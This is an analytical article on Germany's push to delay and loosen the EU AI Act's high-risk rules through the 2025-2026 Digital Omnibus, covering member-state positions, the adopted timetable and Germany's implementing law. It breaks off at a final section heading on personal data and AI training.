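# Germany's position on the EU Digital Omnibus and the delay of the AI Act

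## The AI Act's high-risk rules and the proposal to change them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Since mid-2025 the German government has pressed the EU to postpone and loosen parts of it, mainly through Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger and Chancellor Friedrich Merz. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed changes on 19 November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the part on AI became law in July 2026. Germany's main demands were a later start for the rules on high-risk AI systems, changes to the substance of the AI Act and of EU data law, and relief for industrial AI, a political term for AI in production and in industrial products.

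When the Commission made its proposal, the Act's bans on certain AI practices and its duties for makers of general-purpose AI models already applied. Most of its rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and the dispute was mainly about these rules.

### What makes a system high-risk

The Act allows high-risk AI systems on the market only if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. *Article 6*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, describes two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

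Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use, listing sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of automated tools that match applicants to jobs and rank them, because such tools can perpetuate past discrimination. An Annex III system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The provider must document that judgement before selling the system. The exception never applies to systems that profile people.

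Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on machines, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. For example, software that examines scans for signs of a tumour can be a medical device in its own right. If medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, the software is also a high-risk AI system.

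Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the AI Act applies directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU instead writes corresponding AI requirements into the product law. The 2026 law moved machines from Section A to Section B.

### What companies must do, and from when

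Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The law firm page Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists the core requirements, which fill Articles 9 to 15 of the Act:

- risk management
- data and data governance
- technical documentation
- record-keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

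The provider must also run a quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment (the formal check that it meets the requirements) and monitor it after sale.

Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, have fewer obligations. They must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Article 26(11) also requires them to inform affected people, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* notes. Article 27 requires certain deployers, such as public bodies, to assess the system's effects on people's rights in a fundamental rights impact assessment. In the hiring example, the software company examines its training data for bias and writes the technical file, while the employer tells applicants that the tool is in use and appoints someone who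 can overrule its ranking.

Article 113 originally set 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general start date, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*. The high-risk rules were to apply to Annex III systems from that date and to Annex I products from 2 August 2027.

The start dates also determine which systems must comply. Article 111 of the Act largely exempts systems already on the market on the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission proposed to clarify that this exemption covers a whole type and model. A company that lawfully sells one unit before the date could then keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements. A later start therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August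 2030 in any case.

### Why late standards became the reason for delay

The Act states its requirements in general terms. For instance, a provider must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify how a company should measure accuracy for a given product. European technical standards, called harmonised standards, are meant to fill this gap by translating the legal requirements into procedures, tests and documents.

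Companies do not have to follow the standards, but doing so gives them a legal advantage. Under the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the mandate for this work, a system that meets the standards is presumed to conform with Articles 9 to 15, so far as the standards cover them. An authority that doubts the system then has to show what is wrong with it. Without a standard, a company must interpret the law itself, defend that interpretation, and perhaps redo the work when the standard appears.

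Some of the product laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act let a manufacturer assess its own product, instead of paying an outside body, if it applies harmonised standards. Under Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also applies standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, for the AI requirements. Until either exists, the manufacturer cannot assess its own product.

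CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are responsible for the work, which ran late. A draft normally goes through an Enquiry, in which national members and stakeholders comment, and then a Formal Vote. On 23 October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an "exceptional and temporary measure", if the Enquiry on an AI standard ended positively, they would skip the Formal Vote and hold the comments over for the next version. The Enquiry on the quality management standard had not yet opened at that point, little more than nine months before the Annex III rules were due.

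According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must review each standard against the Act after the standards bodies publish it, and the presumption of conformity begins only once the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette, publishes a reference to the standard. The Commission expected the first AI standards to appear in 2026, with its review to follow. A company preparing for 2 August 2026 could not count on having a usable standard by that date, let alone time to apply it.

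The lack of harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools became the main official argument for a delay. In its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission reported that its consultations had revealed this gap and that it threatened to raise costs and slow innovation. The Commission also pointed to member states that were late in designating their supervisory authorities and the bodies that assess products. National governments were therefore partly responsible for the conditions that justified the postponement.

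The Commission's argument for a delay is strong on cost but weaker on necessity. Standards are voluntary, the legal duties exist without them, and the Act lets the Commission write common specifications if standards do not arrive. The Commission argued that keeping the original date no longer justified the extra expense, not that compliance was impossible.

### The Digital Omnibus and its timing mechanism

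An omnibus, in EU usage, is a bill or package that amends several laws at once. The law firm guide Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) sorts the content of this one into AI, cybersecurity and data. Legally it consisted of two proposals:

- **The AI omnibus**, COM(2025) 836, amends the AI Act and makes a small adjustment to the EU's civil aviation law.
- **The data omnibus**, COM(2025) 837, amends data, privacy and cybersecurity law. Its official title, which the consultation page *Digital package* reproduces, includes the General Data Protection Regulation and the Data Act among the laws to amend, and four older acts to repeal.

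Only the AI proposal had a deadline. If Parliament and Council had not changed the AI Act before 2 August 2026, the Annex III rules would have started to apply that day, even if the standards were not ready.

The Commission did not simply propose a new date. It tied the start of the high-risk rules to a decision of its own, in four steps:

1. The Commission examines whether adequate support for compliance exists. This can mean harmonised standards, but common specifications or Commission guidelines may also suffice.
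2. If it finds the support adequate, it adopts a formal decision confirming this.
3. The rules then apply six months after the decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I products.
4. If no decision comes, or comes too late to matter, the rules apply anyway from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 February 2027, Annex III systems would have had to comply from 1 August 2027 and Annex I products from 1 February 2028. A decision on 1 September 2027 would have had no effect on the timing, because both latest start dates would have arrived first. The mechanism would have postponed the Annex III rules by at most 16 months and the Annex I rules by at most 12.

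Kennedys pointed out that the existence of standards would not have been enough to start the countdown, because that required a decision by the Commission. The Commission would therefore have controlled the timing within the outer limits. A provider of hiring software, for example, would have known the latest possible start date but not the actual one, and might have had only six months' notice. The final law dropped the mechanism and made the two latest dates fixed.

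The idea differs from a "stop the clock", the Brussels expression for postponing when obligations apply without changing the obligations themselves. Germany had requested a one-year postponement of this kind. Beyond timing, the Commission used the AI omnibus to propose extending relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, turning companies' duty to train staff in AI into a task for public authorities, and removing the registration duty for Annex III systems whose providers consider them not to be high-risk. It also wanted to give its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, sole supervision of many systems built on them.

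The European Commission estimated that the whole AI proposal would save roughly €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since the same systems would face the same requirements. This is true of the content of the rules, but it does not account for the people affected by high-risk systems during the extra months, or for the systems that a later date exempts.

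### Who forms Germany's position

The Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS) leads the German government's work on the AI Act. The Merz government created the ministry when it took office in May 2025. Its first minister, Wildberger, previously ran the electronics retail group Ceconomy. The BMDS drafted the German law that implements the AI Act, including the arrangements for national supervision.

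The ministry that leads on a subject cannot settle it alone. Under Article 65 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the chancellor sets general policy guidelines, each minister runs a department independently within them, and the cabinet resolves disagreements between ministers. The BMDS therefore has to agree Germany's position with other ministries whose fields the AI Act touches, such as economic affairs, justice and labour. If they cannot agree, Germany usually abstains in Brussels, which happens often enough to be known as the "German vote". A public demand by Wildberger or Merz is thus a strong sign of the government's direction, but German officials may later take a different position in negotiations.

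The federal states also have a voice through the Bundesrat, which represents them. The Commission's AI proposal reached the Bundesrat on 16 January 2026 as a printed paper, *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026). The federal government also has a legal duty to inform the chamber about such proposals.

Before publishing its proposal, the Commission discussed its simplification plans with Germany and the other member states in Council working parties in June and September 2025 and asked for their views. Once the proposal was out, Germany acted as one of 27 governments in the Council. The Council decides on such laws by qualified majority, so Germany needs allies there even though it is the largest member state.

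### From proposal to law

The AI omnibus followed the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the European Parliament and the Council must adopt the same text. The member states agreed the Council's negotiating mandate, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators from both institutions then met the Commission in trilogues, the closed talks in which the EU finalises most of its laws.

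Parliament and the Council, with Cyprus negotiating for the Council, reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May 2026, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reported. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 13 May. Parliament's two lead committees approved it on 2 June, by 93 votes to 4 with 15 abstentions.

The full Parliament voted on 16 June and, according to the Council of the EU's *Ergebnis der ersten Lesung des Europäischen Parlaments* (2026), adopted the compromise and no other amendment. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that in the debate the day before, the liberal Renew group and groups further right complained that the simplification did not go far enough. The Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" in reopening the Act at all, though they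 welcomed a new ban on "nudification" apps, which generate intimate images of people without their consent.

The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that the Council approved the law on 29 June 2026, at a meeting of employment, social, health and consumer ministers in Luxembourg. The Official Journal published it on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would otherwise have begun to apply.

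## The request to delay the high-risk rules by a year

### How the request developed

On 6 June 2025, a month after becoming digital minister, Karsten Wildberger said in Luxembourg, where the EU's telecommunications ministers were meeting, that Germany was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines" in the AI Act, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025). He argued that the standards were late and that without them companies lacked a critical prerequisite for complying.

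Other governments went further at the same meeting. heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy industry minister, proposed postponing parts of the Act by two years. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called for a general moratorium on new digital rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, warned that even talking about a delay would make companies less willing to apply the rules. But she would not rule one out if the standards were not ready in time.

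Germany then sought an agreement with France, and on 29 August 2025 the two governments adopted a joint economic agenda, the *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (Bundesregierung, 2025). In point 21 they promised the Commission a joint proposal for simplifying EU law on AI, cybersecurity and data, including a joint statement on the general application of the AI Act. Point 21 does not mention a postponement.

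The German government made a one-year delay its official request on 23 October 2025, when it sent Brussels a position paper of more than ten pages after weeks of internal negotiation. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes the delay, which would cover both Annex III systems and Annex I products, as the most important proposal. The government also asked for changes to the substance of the AI Act and data law.

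France publicly supported the delay on 18 November 2025, at the Berlin summit on European digital sovereignty announced in the August agenda. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, backed a 12-month pause (CADE Project, *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*). "The AI Act now comes with too many uncertainties," she said. She argued that the United States and China were leading and that Europe should not hold back its own companies (Armangau and Genovese, 2025, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that unnecessary EU digital regulation "must not hinder European innovative strength" (German Federal Government, 2025, *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*).

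Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, both welcomed a one-year postponement, according to heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*. The article mistakenly describes the postponed rules as rules for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A CV-screening tool is high-risk because of its use, whether or not it runs on a large language model. In a joint paper on changes to EU law, the two governments also demanded, among other things, that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, apply to cloud services, according to heise online.

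By the summit, Wildberger was making a broader argument than in June. He still supported a delay, but he also spoke of a "learn-by-mistakes" approach in which Europe would not exclude every risk in advance. "Let's first build the products," he said, and then look closely at whether they are safe. His June argument about missing standards justifies a delay only until the standards arrive. Building products before checking their safety conflicts with the Act itself, which requires providers to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before they sell it.

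It is hard to tell how much the German request influenced the Commission. Virkkunen had already left open the possibility of a delay in June. A leaked draft that Armangau and Genovese described on the eve of the proposal delayed the rules for uses such as CV analysis until December 2027, four months later than Germany and France had requested. Franco-German support probably mattered more afterwards, when the Commission's proposal needed a qualified majority in the Council.

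### Which governments agreed

According to CADE Project, Sweden and Czechia had argued for months before the summit for a later start, while Spain and the Netherlands objected that a delay would weaken safeguards before they took effect.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains comments that 21 governments made in February 2026 on the second draft of the Council's position. The draft set fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Sweden strongly supported these dates, Hungary agreed with them, and Denmark, Estonia and Ireland also favoured a fixed extension.

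Austria still wanted the requirements to apply on the original dates. It proposed postponing only the penalties, so that supervisory authorities could advise companies or order corrections in the meantime without fining them.

Delaying the rules would increase the number of existing systems that Article 111 exempts, and Spain tried to limit this side effect. It wrote that the exemption left such systems "devoid of effective regulatory oversight" and proposed that all of them comply by 2 August 2030, the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Spain called the change highly desirable but not a red line.

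Austria, Belgium, Greece, Spain and Poland resisted a different delay more firmly. The draft gave providers of generative AI already on the market six more months, until February 2027, to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Poland called this delay a red line because of the risk of manipulated content during elections, although it was willing to consider a shorter transition.

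### Why the Council chose fixed dates

Germany agreed with the reasoning behind the Commission's plan to tie the start dates to the availability of support, because it considered timely standards indispensable. But in its February comments it warned that the mechanism risked "adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". Companies cannot easily plan staffing, testing and product launches without knowing their deadline. Ireland and Estonia gave the same reason for preferring fixed dates.

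Germany also objected to the Commission's control over the timing. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the Commission alone would have decided when the support was adequate. If the movable dates stayed in the law, Germany wanted a stronger say for the member states and the AI Board, where they coordinate how the Act is applied. It also wanted the law to state the criteria for the decision.

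Germany preferred a fixed 12-month extension for both annexes, with close monitoring of the standards and guidelines. The table compares this request with the other timetables for a tool that screens job applications and for medical software that looks for tumours in scans and needs an outside assessment before sale. The new law treats machines differently.

| Timetable | CV-screening tool (Annex III) | Medical scan software (Annex I) |
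|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| German request | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission proposal | 6 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 |
| Adopted law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delay in the adopted law | 16 months | 12 months |

The adopted delay matches Germany's request for the scan software and is four months longer than requested for the CV-screening tool. National Law Review (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses whose rules are delayed to December 2027.

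Turning the Commission's two latest possible start dates into fixed ones gave companies certainty, but it meant the rules could not start earlier if the standards were ready sooner. Although the German government opposed linking the start to the publication of standards, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2025) had welcomed the link.

A fixed date also does not ensure that the standards will be ready in time. Denmark pointed out that the Commission had already missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and that the draft seemed to postpone this duty too. It asked for the guidelines at least six months before the rules apply. Estonia wanted the law to require the Commission to deliver standards, specifications and guidelines far enough ahead of the new deadlines for companies to adjust.

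The legislative process also created uncertainty. Finland warned in February that additions to the proposal could push its adoption close to August 2026, and asked that companies be told the new dates well in advance. The final law came only days before the old start date, so until then a cautious company had to prepare for both the old and new dates.

### The case for delay and the objections to it

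Supporters of the delay argued that complying without standards would be expensive and would not necessarily make products safer. Estonia added that standards help ensure the quality of AI systems and trust in them.

The objection is that the people the high-risk rules are meant to protect must wait longer for that protection. The adopted delay postpones by 16 months the AI Act's requirements that providers of hiring tools examine their training data for bias and that employers tell job applicants when they use such tools. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but applicants who do not know that a tool is in use will find it difficult to rely on those laws.

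The Catholic welfare association Caritas based this argument on its own work. Its roughly 25,000 facilities and services in Germany support about 12 million people a year, many of them in areas that Annex III covers, such as education, access to public benefits, and asylum. Caritas wrote in its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Caritasverbands zum Digital-Omnibus-Vorschlag* (2026) that its clients often belong to disadvantaged groups with a higher risk of discrimination by AI systems. It asked the EU to speed up work on the standards instead of moving the deadline.

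Caritas also spoke as an organisation that has to comply, since some of its member associations develop or use AI systems. Many had already planned around the original dates, and most are too small to have a legal department. This weakens the claim that a delay helps everyone who must follow the rules, because it devalues the work of those who prepared on time. If a delay was unavoidable, Caritas wanted a single fixed date of 2 October 2027 for all high-risk systems. That would have given Annex III systems 14 extra months but Annex I products only two.

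The EU's data protection authorities were more cautious. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, published a joint opinion on 21 January 2026. According to Mondaq's (2026) summary, they supported solving practical problems with the Act but were concerned about postponing its core duties while AI was developing so quickly. They asked the legislators to minimise delays and consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

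Before the package was published, three digital rights groups wrote to Virkkunen that the planned changes "go far beyond mere simplification" and would deregulate core parts of data protection law and the AI Act. Members of the European Parliament told Armangau and Genovese that the changes would increase risks for consumers and mainly benefit large US technology companies, which they accused of stalling on compliance. Members of several political groups, including Renew, signalled that they would vote against the proposal. Renew later criticised the simplification as too timid.

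The Commission replied to the concern about rights by saying that the requirements would stay the same, but this does not address what happens before they apply. It estimated the savings from the delay but not the harm that earlier rules might have prevented, so the evidence covers the delay's benefits much better than its harms.

Austria's proposal to suspend fines was an option between keeping the original date and a full delay. Providers that made an honest mistake in interpreting the Act would not have been fined, and applicants would have had their protections from August 2026. The proposal would have worked less well for some Annex I products. Without standards, manufacturers that normally assess their own products would still have needed an outside body, and member states were late in designating such bodies. The case for a full delay was therefore stronger for these products than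 for hiring software, although hiring software received the longer postponement.

### Why industry wanted more than a year

German business associations mostly considered a year too short. In its paper *digital fitness check*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) asked for a 24-month delay for all high-risk rules. It expected up to 35 standards and estimated that companies would need at least 12 months to implement each one.

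The BDI estimates that companies need 12 months to apply the standards. On that estimate, the delay the German government requested would have been long enough for Annex III systems only if the standards had been ready by 2 August 2026. Under the adopted date, they must be ready by 2 December 2026. The Commission must still review each standard, so even the longer delay leaves little room if the estimate is realistic. However, the BDI has an interest in a late start, and companies can begin work from drafts before a standard is final.

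Makers of medical devices, which are Annex I products, made a similar request. In *Simplification* (2025), their association BVMed asked for at least 24 more months and warned that established and safe devices could otherwise disappear from the European market. BVMed pointed to the EU's medical device law, whose deadlines legislators had to extend several times. This precedent supports the view that complex product rules take longer than planned. It also suggests that a first postponement may not be the last, which gives companies a reason to put off preparing, as Virkkunen had warned in June 2025.

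In its *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), the internet industry association eco called the longer deadlines a positive but insufficient step and argued that general-purpose AI models should benefit from them too. The adopted postponement of the high-risk rules did not extend to those models.

### Germany's own missed deadline

Germany was itself late in naming its supervisory authorities. Both the European Commission and the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), cited this problem alongside the missing standards.

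The government's implementing bill, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, acknowledges that every member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the outside bodies that assess products, and a market surveillance authority checks systems on the market. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), the cabinet adopted the bill only on 11 February 2026, more than six months after the deadline. The Merz government had taken office less than three months before that deadline, so its predecessor shares the responsibility for missing it.

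Later in February Germany also suggested that the Council either extend the deadline for setting up national supervision or agree a standstill period before the Commission opens infringement proceedings, the legal action it can take against a state that breaches EU law. Ireland asked the other governments to consider the idea. Because the deadline had passed almost seven months earlier, an extension would have had to excuse an existing breach. The suggestion would have protected governments but not directly helped companies, which need working authorities to answer their questions and approve assessment bodies.

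Wildberger presented the bill to the Bundestag on 20 March 2026. In his speech, *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (2026), he said that the government was pressing for changes to the Act in Brussels, but that the Act already in force required Germany to name its authorities. Under the bill, existing market surveillance authorities would take on AI in the sectors they already supervise, rather than a new AI "super-authority", so that companies would keep their usual contacts. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, would coordinate them, receive complaints from the public and run a test environment where companies can try out new AI systems under supervision.

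He also repeated his case against strict regulation, telling the chamber that if Europe regulated away every risk in advance, others would set the standards. He described a Munich founder whose AI makes production up to 20 per cent more efficient. The founder's first customer was an American company, he said, because the legal framework there was faster and implementation simpler. The story is weak evidence for delaying the high-risk rules, because they did not yet apply in Germany and do not cover every AI tool used in a factory. He also called safety a "moat" that protects German companies from competitors, and said that trustworthiness would become a decisive advantage in regulated fields such as health care and industry. That argument favours clear rules that apply early, at least in those fields.

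The Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The government published it in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and it entered into force the next day, four days short of a year after the EU deadline. The Bundesnetzagentur announced in the press release *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) that it was immediately taking up its central role in implementing the AI Act. The German authorities now have until December 2027 to prepare to supervise compliance with the first of the postponed high-risk rules.

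## Germany's requests to change the AI Act and data law

Besides the extra year, the German position paper of 23 October 2025 proposed dropping or narrowing several duties in the AI Act and rewriting parts of EU data law. Germany added detail and new requests in its comments to the Council in early 2026. On 21 April 2026 the BMDS sent a summary of the government's position to the Bundesrat, which had called in December 2025 for a review of the EU's AI rules.

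In that reply, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) wrote that it had consistently pushed for more ambitious changes that would not reduce the protection the AI Act provides. This description fits some of its requests better than others.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. A welfare office that buys software to help decide who receives a benefit, for example, must set out how it will use the software, which groups the software could affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe who will oversee the system and how people can complain, and send the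 results to the supervisory authority.

Germany's October paper proposed deleting this assessment without replacement, as heise online reported. The Bundesregierung explained in its April reply that it considered the data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, sufficient. It added that the European Parliament was taking essentially the same position in the trilogues. The Council's draft of February 2026 left Article 27 unchanged.

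The two assessments overlap considerably. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to assess in advance any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. These go beyond privacy, and the GDPR names discrimination as a possible harm. The welfare office would normally have to carry out this assessment too, since its software processes claimants' data. However, Article 27(4) of the AI Act already deals with the overlap by requiring a deployer to add only what its data protection assessment has not covered.

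The GDPR assessment covers whether the data processing is necessary and proportionate, while the Article 27 assessment covers how the system is used and expressly includes affected groups, human oversight and complaints. Authorities also receive less information under the GDPR, because an organisation must consult the data protection authority only if a high risk remains after it has taken precautions, whereas under Article 27 the deployer must report its results in every case. A thorough data protection assessment could cover most of what Article 27 requires, but deleting the article would remove the obligation to do so. The government is therefore convincing on duplication, but it has not shown that the level of protection would stay the same.

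Germany also wanted to limit a related duty in Article 9 of the Act, which requires providers to look for risks to fundamental rights as part of their risk management. In *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, which collects the governments' comments of February 2026, Germany proposed an exception for rights that the system's intended purpose obviously does not directly affect, and for risks that product law already addresses. The maker of scan-reading software, for example, would not have to consider freedom of assembly. But discrimination is often indirect. A tool that scores recorded job interviews has no purpose related to disability, yet it may mark down applicants with a speech impairment.

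### Lighter duties for companies

Germany asked the EU to let all small and medium-sized companies, meaning those with up to 249 employees and €50 million in turnover, meet parts of the AI Act's quality management requirement in a simplified way. The Act requires providers to have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incidents. Article 63 limits the simplified option to microenterprises, which have fewer than 10 employees and an annual turnover of no more than €2 million.

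heise online wrote that, going by EU statistics, this would exempt 99 per cent of companies in the EU from many of the Act's obligations. The figure describes the share of companies that are small or medium-sized. Most of them do not develop high-risk AI and so have no such obligations in the first place. Those that do would not be exempt either. The Council draft, which included the extension, let them simplify "certain elements" of quality management and stated that they must still meet the requirements for high-risk systems. It also excluded companies with partner or linked enterprises, so a large group could not use the option through a small subsidiary.

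The article's stronger objection is that a digital company can have a large impact with few employees and little turnover. A firm of 40 people can sell a hiring tool that ranks hundreds of thousands of applicants, and it would rely on quality management to find and correct a fault. The effect of the change depends on which elements of quality management the Commission's guidelines allow companies to simplify.

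Germany welcomed the extension in its February comments but was more cautious about relief for somewhat larger companies. It was generally open to such relief but wanted to examine each provision separately.

Germany also supported ending companies' legal duty to train their staff in AI, which it said had caused too much uncertainty. It preferred a statement in the law's preamble on the importance of training, together with practical guidelines and free online courses. Estonia and Slovenia wanted companies to remain responsible for training. Slovenia argued that public support should not replace clear, binding obligations, because employees need to understand the limits of the systems they use.

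Germany asked that banks and insurers that comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT security in finance, be treated as also meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A bank that reports a serious incident under DORA would not have to report it again under the AI Act. Spain agreed on the condition that the other law was at least as detailed and dealt specifically with AI systems. This condition matters because a bank can secure its network well and still overlook an attack that manipulates a model's training data.

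### Research and tests on real people

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that tests an unfinished high-risk system on actual job applicants or patients must follow the Act's rules for such tests, which include an agreed testing plan and inspections by the authorities.

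Germany wanted to remove this exception. In its February comments, it proposed adding "including testing under real world conditions" to the list of exempt activities. It also asked the EU to clarify that researchers who release a general-purpose model as open source are not placing it on the market. A separate exemption covers systems specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Germany proposed dropping the condition "specifically developed", so the exemption could also cover a system built for other purposes but put into service only for research.

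The exemption ends when a company sells the system or puts it into service, so a finished hiring tool would still have to comply. The news site heise online therefore went too far when it warned that the change could completely erode the rules. Its concern was that training an AI model is always research and development, and that the exemption is not limited to research institutions. The more serious problem is that people involved in a test can lose a job or receive the wrong treatment because of a system not yet shown to be safe. Germany's wording still required tests to comply with other EU law, such as the GDPR, but would have exempted them from the AI Act's own safeguards.

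The Commission had proposed a narrower change, extending real-world testing to AI in products such as medical devices but keeping it within the Act's testing rules. Germany supported this extension in general. It also suggested correcting a cross-reference in Article 60 so that the authorities' power to inspect such tests unannounced had the right legal basis. This suggestion is difficult to reconcile with Germany's request for a full exemption, which would leave little for Article 60 to regulate.

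### Which models and systems the Act should cover

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have extra duties if their models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computation used in training, not the model's abilities. A more efficient training method can produce the same abilities with less computation.

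The October paper therefore proposed criteria that go beyond computing power. The Act already allows the Commission to classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. Depending on the criteria, Germany's proposal could bring more models under the stricter rules or release some from them. In February 2026, France proposed simply raising the threshold tenfold to 10^26, because the old figure no longer reflected the state of the art. That could only reduce the number of models covered automatically. Germany did not return to the threshold in its February comments.

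It concentrated instead on companies that adapt someone else's model. Under its proposal, a company that buys a general-purpose model and trains it further would become a model provider only if it used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A machine builder that trains a purchased model on its own repair manuals would normally stay far below that limit. Sharing a model only within a corporate group would not make a company a provider either.

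The German federal government told the Bundesrat that it also regularly called on the Commission to revise its guidelines on the definition of AI, to make clear that simple models such as linear and logistic regression fall outside the Act. Linear regression estimates a number from other numbers, for instance a flat's rent from its size and location. Logistic regression estimates a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

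This is reasonable for an office spreadsheet, but banks have long used logistic regression for credit scoring, a high-risk use under Annex III. A rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether the score comes from a simple formula or a complex network, although the formula is easier to check. Germany's February wording was broader than its April wording and would have excluded systems "primarily based on statistical models", which could cover much of machine learning. Germany also wanted the member states' AI Board to approve any update to the guidelines, which would have given governments a veto over how the Commission interprets the scope of the law.

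The government also told the Bundesrat that it had worked to clarify Annex III and remove certain uses from it, but its reply does not name them. The reply refers in part to the procedure in Article 7(3) of the Act, which allows the Commission to remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and the overall level of protection does not fall. Such removals would be consistent with the government's promise. Germany made one specific request in the February comments, that Annex III expressly exclude AI that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. The Act's preamble already mentioned this exemption, so the change would mainly improve legal certainty.

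### Registration and supervision

Germany objected to the Commission's plan to drop the registration duty for Annex III systems that providers consider not to be high-risk. It wrote that without these entries in the EU's public database, the authorities would have no clear picture of which potentially high-risk systems were in use. It also doubted that the change would save companies much work, since they must still document their assessment and registering takes little extra effort.

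The Council draft kept the registration duty but shortened the form, deleting the provider's summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of countries where it is available. Germany was also sceptical of these cuts, and Italy rejected them because authorities use the summary to decide which systems to examine first. France and Sweden wanted to abolish registration, as the Commission had proposed. France argued that systems that pose no significant risk should not create paperwork before they reach the market. But the provider alone judges whether a system poses such a risk, and the database allows others to find the doubtful cases.

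Germany was also wary of giving the Commission's AI Office more power. Under the proposal, the AI Office alone would supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Germany supported central supervision of very large online platforms and of systems from providers whose models pose a systemic risk, except for AI in regulated products. For other systems, it preferred supervision by the existing national authorities, especially in finance. It argued in its February comments that the choice of supervisor would otherwise depend on who developed the model rather than on how risky the system was. Two identical credit-scoring tools could then have different supervisors.

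In April the Bundesregierung reported that it had also sought effective exceptions for security authorities, so that national bodies would continue to supervise them. Austria and the Netherlands had explained in February that a supervisor gains deep insight into an organisation's data and internal processes. The Netherlands feared that the AI Office could inspect police forces or courts on site. Austria added that supervision in these areas must be independent, and doubted that the AI Office could be. National supervisors must meet the same standard, because an exception protects people only if the national authority is independent of the police or intelligence service it oversees.

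### Personal data and AI training

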